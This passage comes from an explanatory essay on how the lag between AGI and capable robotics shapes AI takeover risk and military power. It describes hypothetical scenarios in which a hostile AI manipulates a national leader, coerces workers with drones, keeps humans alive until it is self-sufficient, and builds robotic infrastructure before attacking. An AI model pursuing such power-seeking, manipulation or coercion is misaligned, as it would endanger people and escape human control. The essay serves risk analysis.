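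The capability lag for a self-sustaining force is the longest lag among the tasks it can't avoid. If robots learned 99% of the necessary tasks within a year but took eight years to learn to repair power stations, the lag would be eight years. For an armed drone that people load, the lag could be close to zero, because the drone already exists and AGI would mainly replace people who work at screens.

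### What a long lag would mean for AI takeover

Cotra says that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make computer chips would destroy the system that keeps it running. A long lag between AGI and robots that can do this work would therefore give even a hostile AI a reason to keep people alive for years.

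A lag in robot dexterity would be less of a safeguard against takeover, because an AI could take power while people continued to do the physical work. Suppose the lag for the hardest tasks is eight years, as it could be if Brooks is right about dexterity and AI can't do much to speed up physical research. Drones that need no human pilots might be available in the first year. For the next seven years, an AI that controlled them could not maintain the industry that supports them by itself. It would have to rely on human helpers, or on machines that people had already built, which would gradually wear out.

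*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a takeover in which an AI first gains power in one country by manipulating and cooperating with people, for example as adviser to an elected leader. It then builds a large robotic infrastructure there before attacking the rest of the world. In this scenario, a longer capability lag would lengthen the building stage, when people could still notice what was happening and stop working.

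The AI might use drones to force people to keep working. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably, though he hopes people would refuse. He doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because the jobs are in so many places. A drone can threaten a technician but can't do the repair, and the technician can deliberately do it badly. An AI that watched closely and understood the work would catch some of this sabotage, but would still need a person to fix it.

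Human rulers could benefit from the same delay between automating soldiers and automating other manual workers. Binder argues that needing taxpayers and soldiers has helped to keep governments accountable. If the delay were long, a government might no longer need many soldiers but would still need workers to run its power plants and factories. Those workers could still strike, but there would be fewer soldiers who could refuse to act against them.

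### Why a short lag would make today's weapons matter less

If robots could do nearly all physical work within a year or two of AGI, the drones and ground robots that armies already had would soon be a small part of military power. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, while needing no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. If its output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Forethought similarly expects that the country leading in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world if industry expanded quickly.

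On this view, the number of autonomous drones in 2026 is a poor measure of the danger after AGI. An AI that could soon run its own factories would have less reason to seize existing weapons and would need human helpers only briefly, so who controls robot factories would matter more than who controls today's arsenals.

But even with a short capability lag, robot production in Binder's own model takes a few years to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. During those years, the new factories would be few and would depend partly on human workers. Anyone trying to seize, defend or destroy them would have to rely largely on weapons that already existed.
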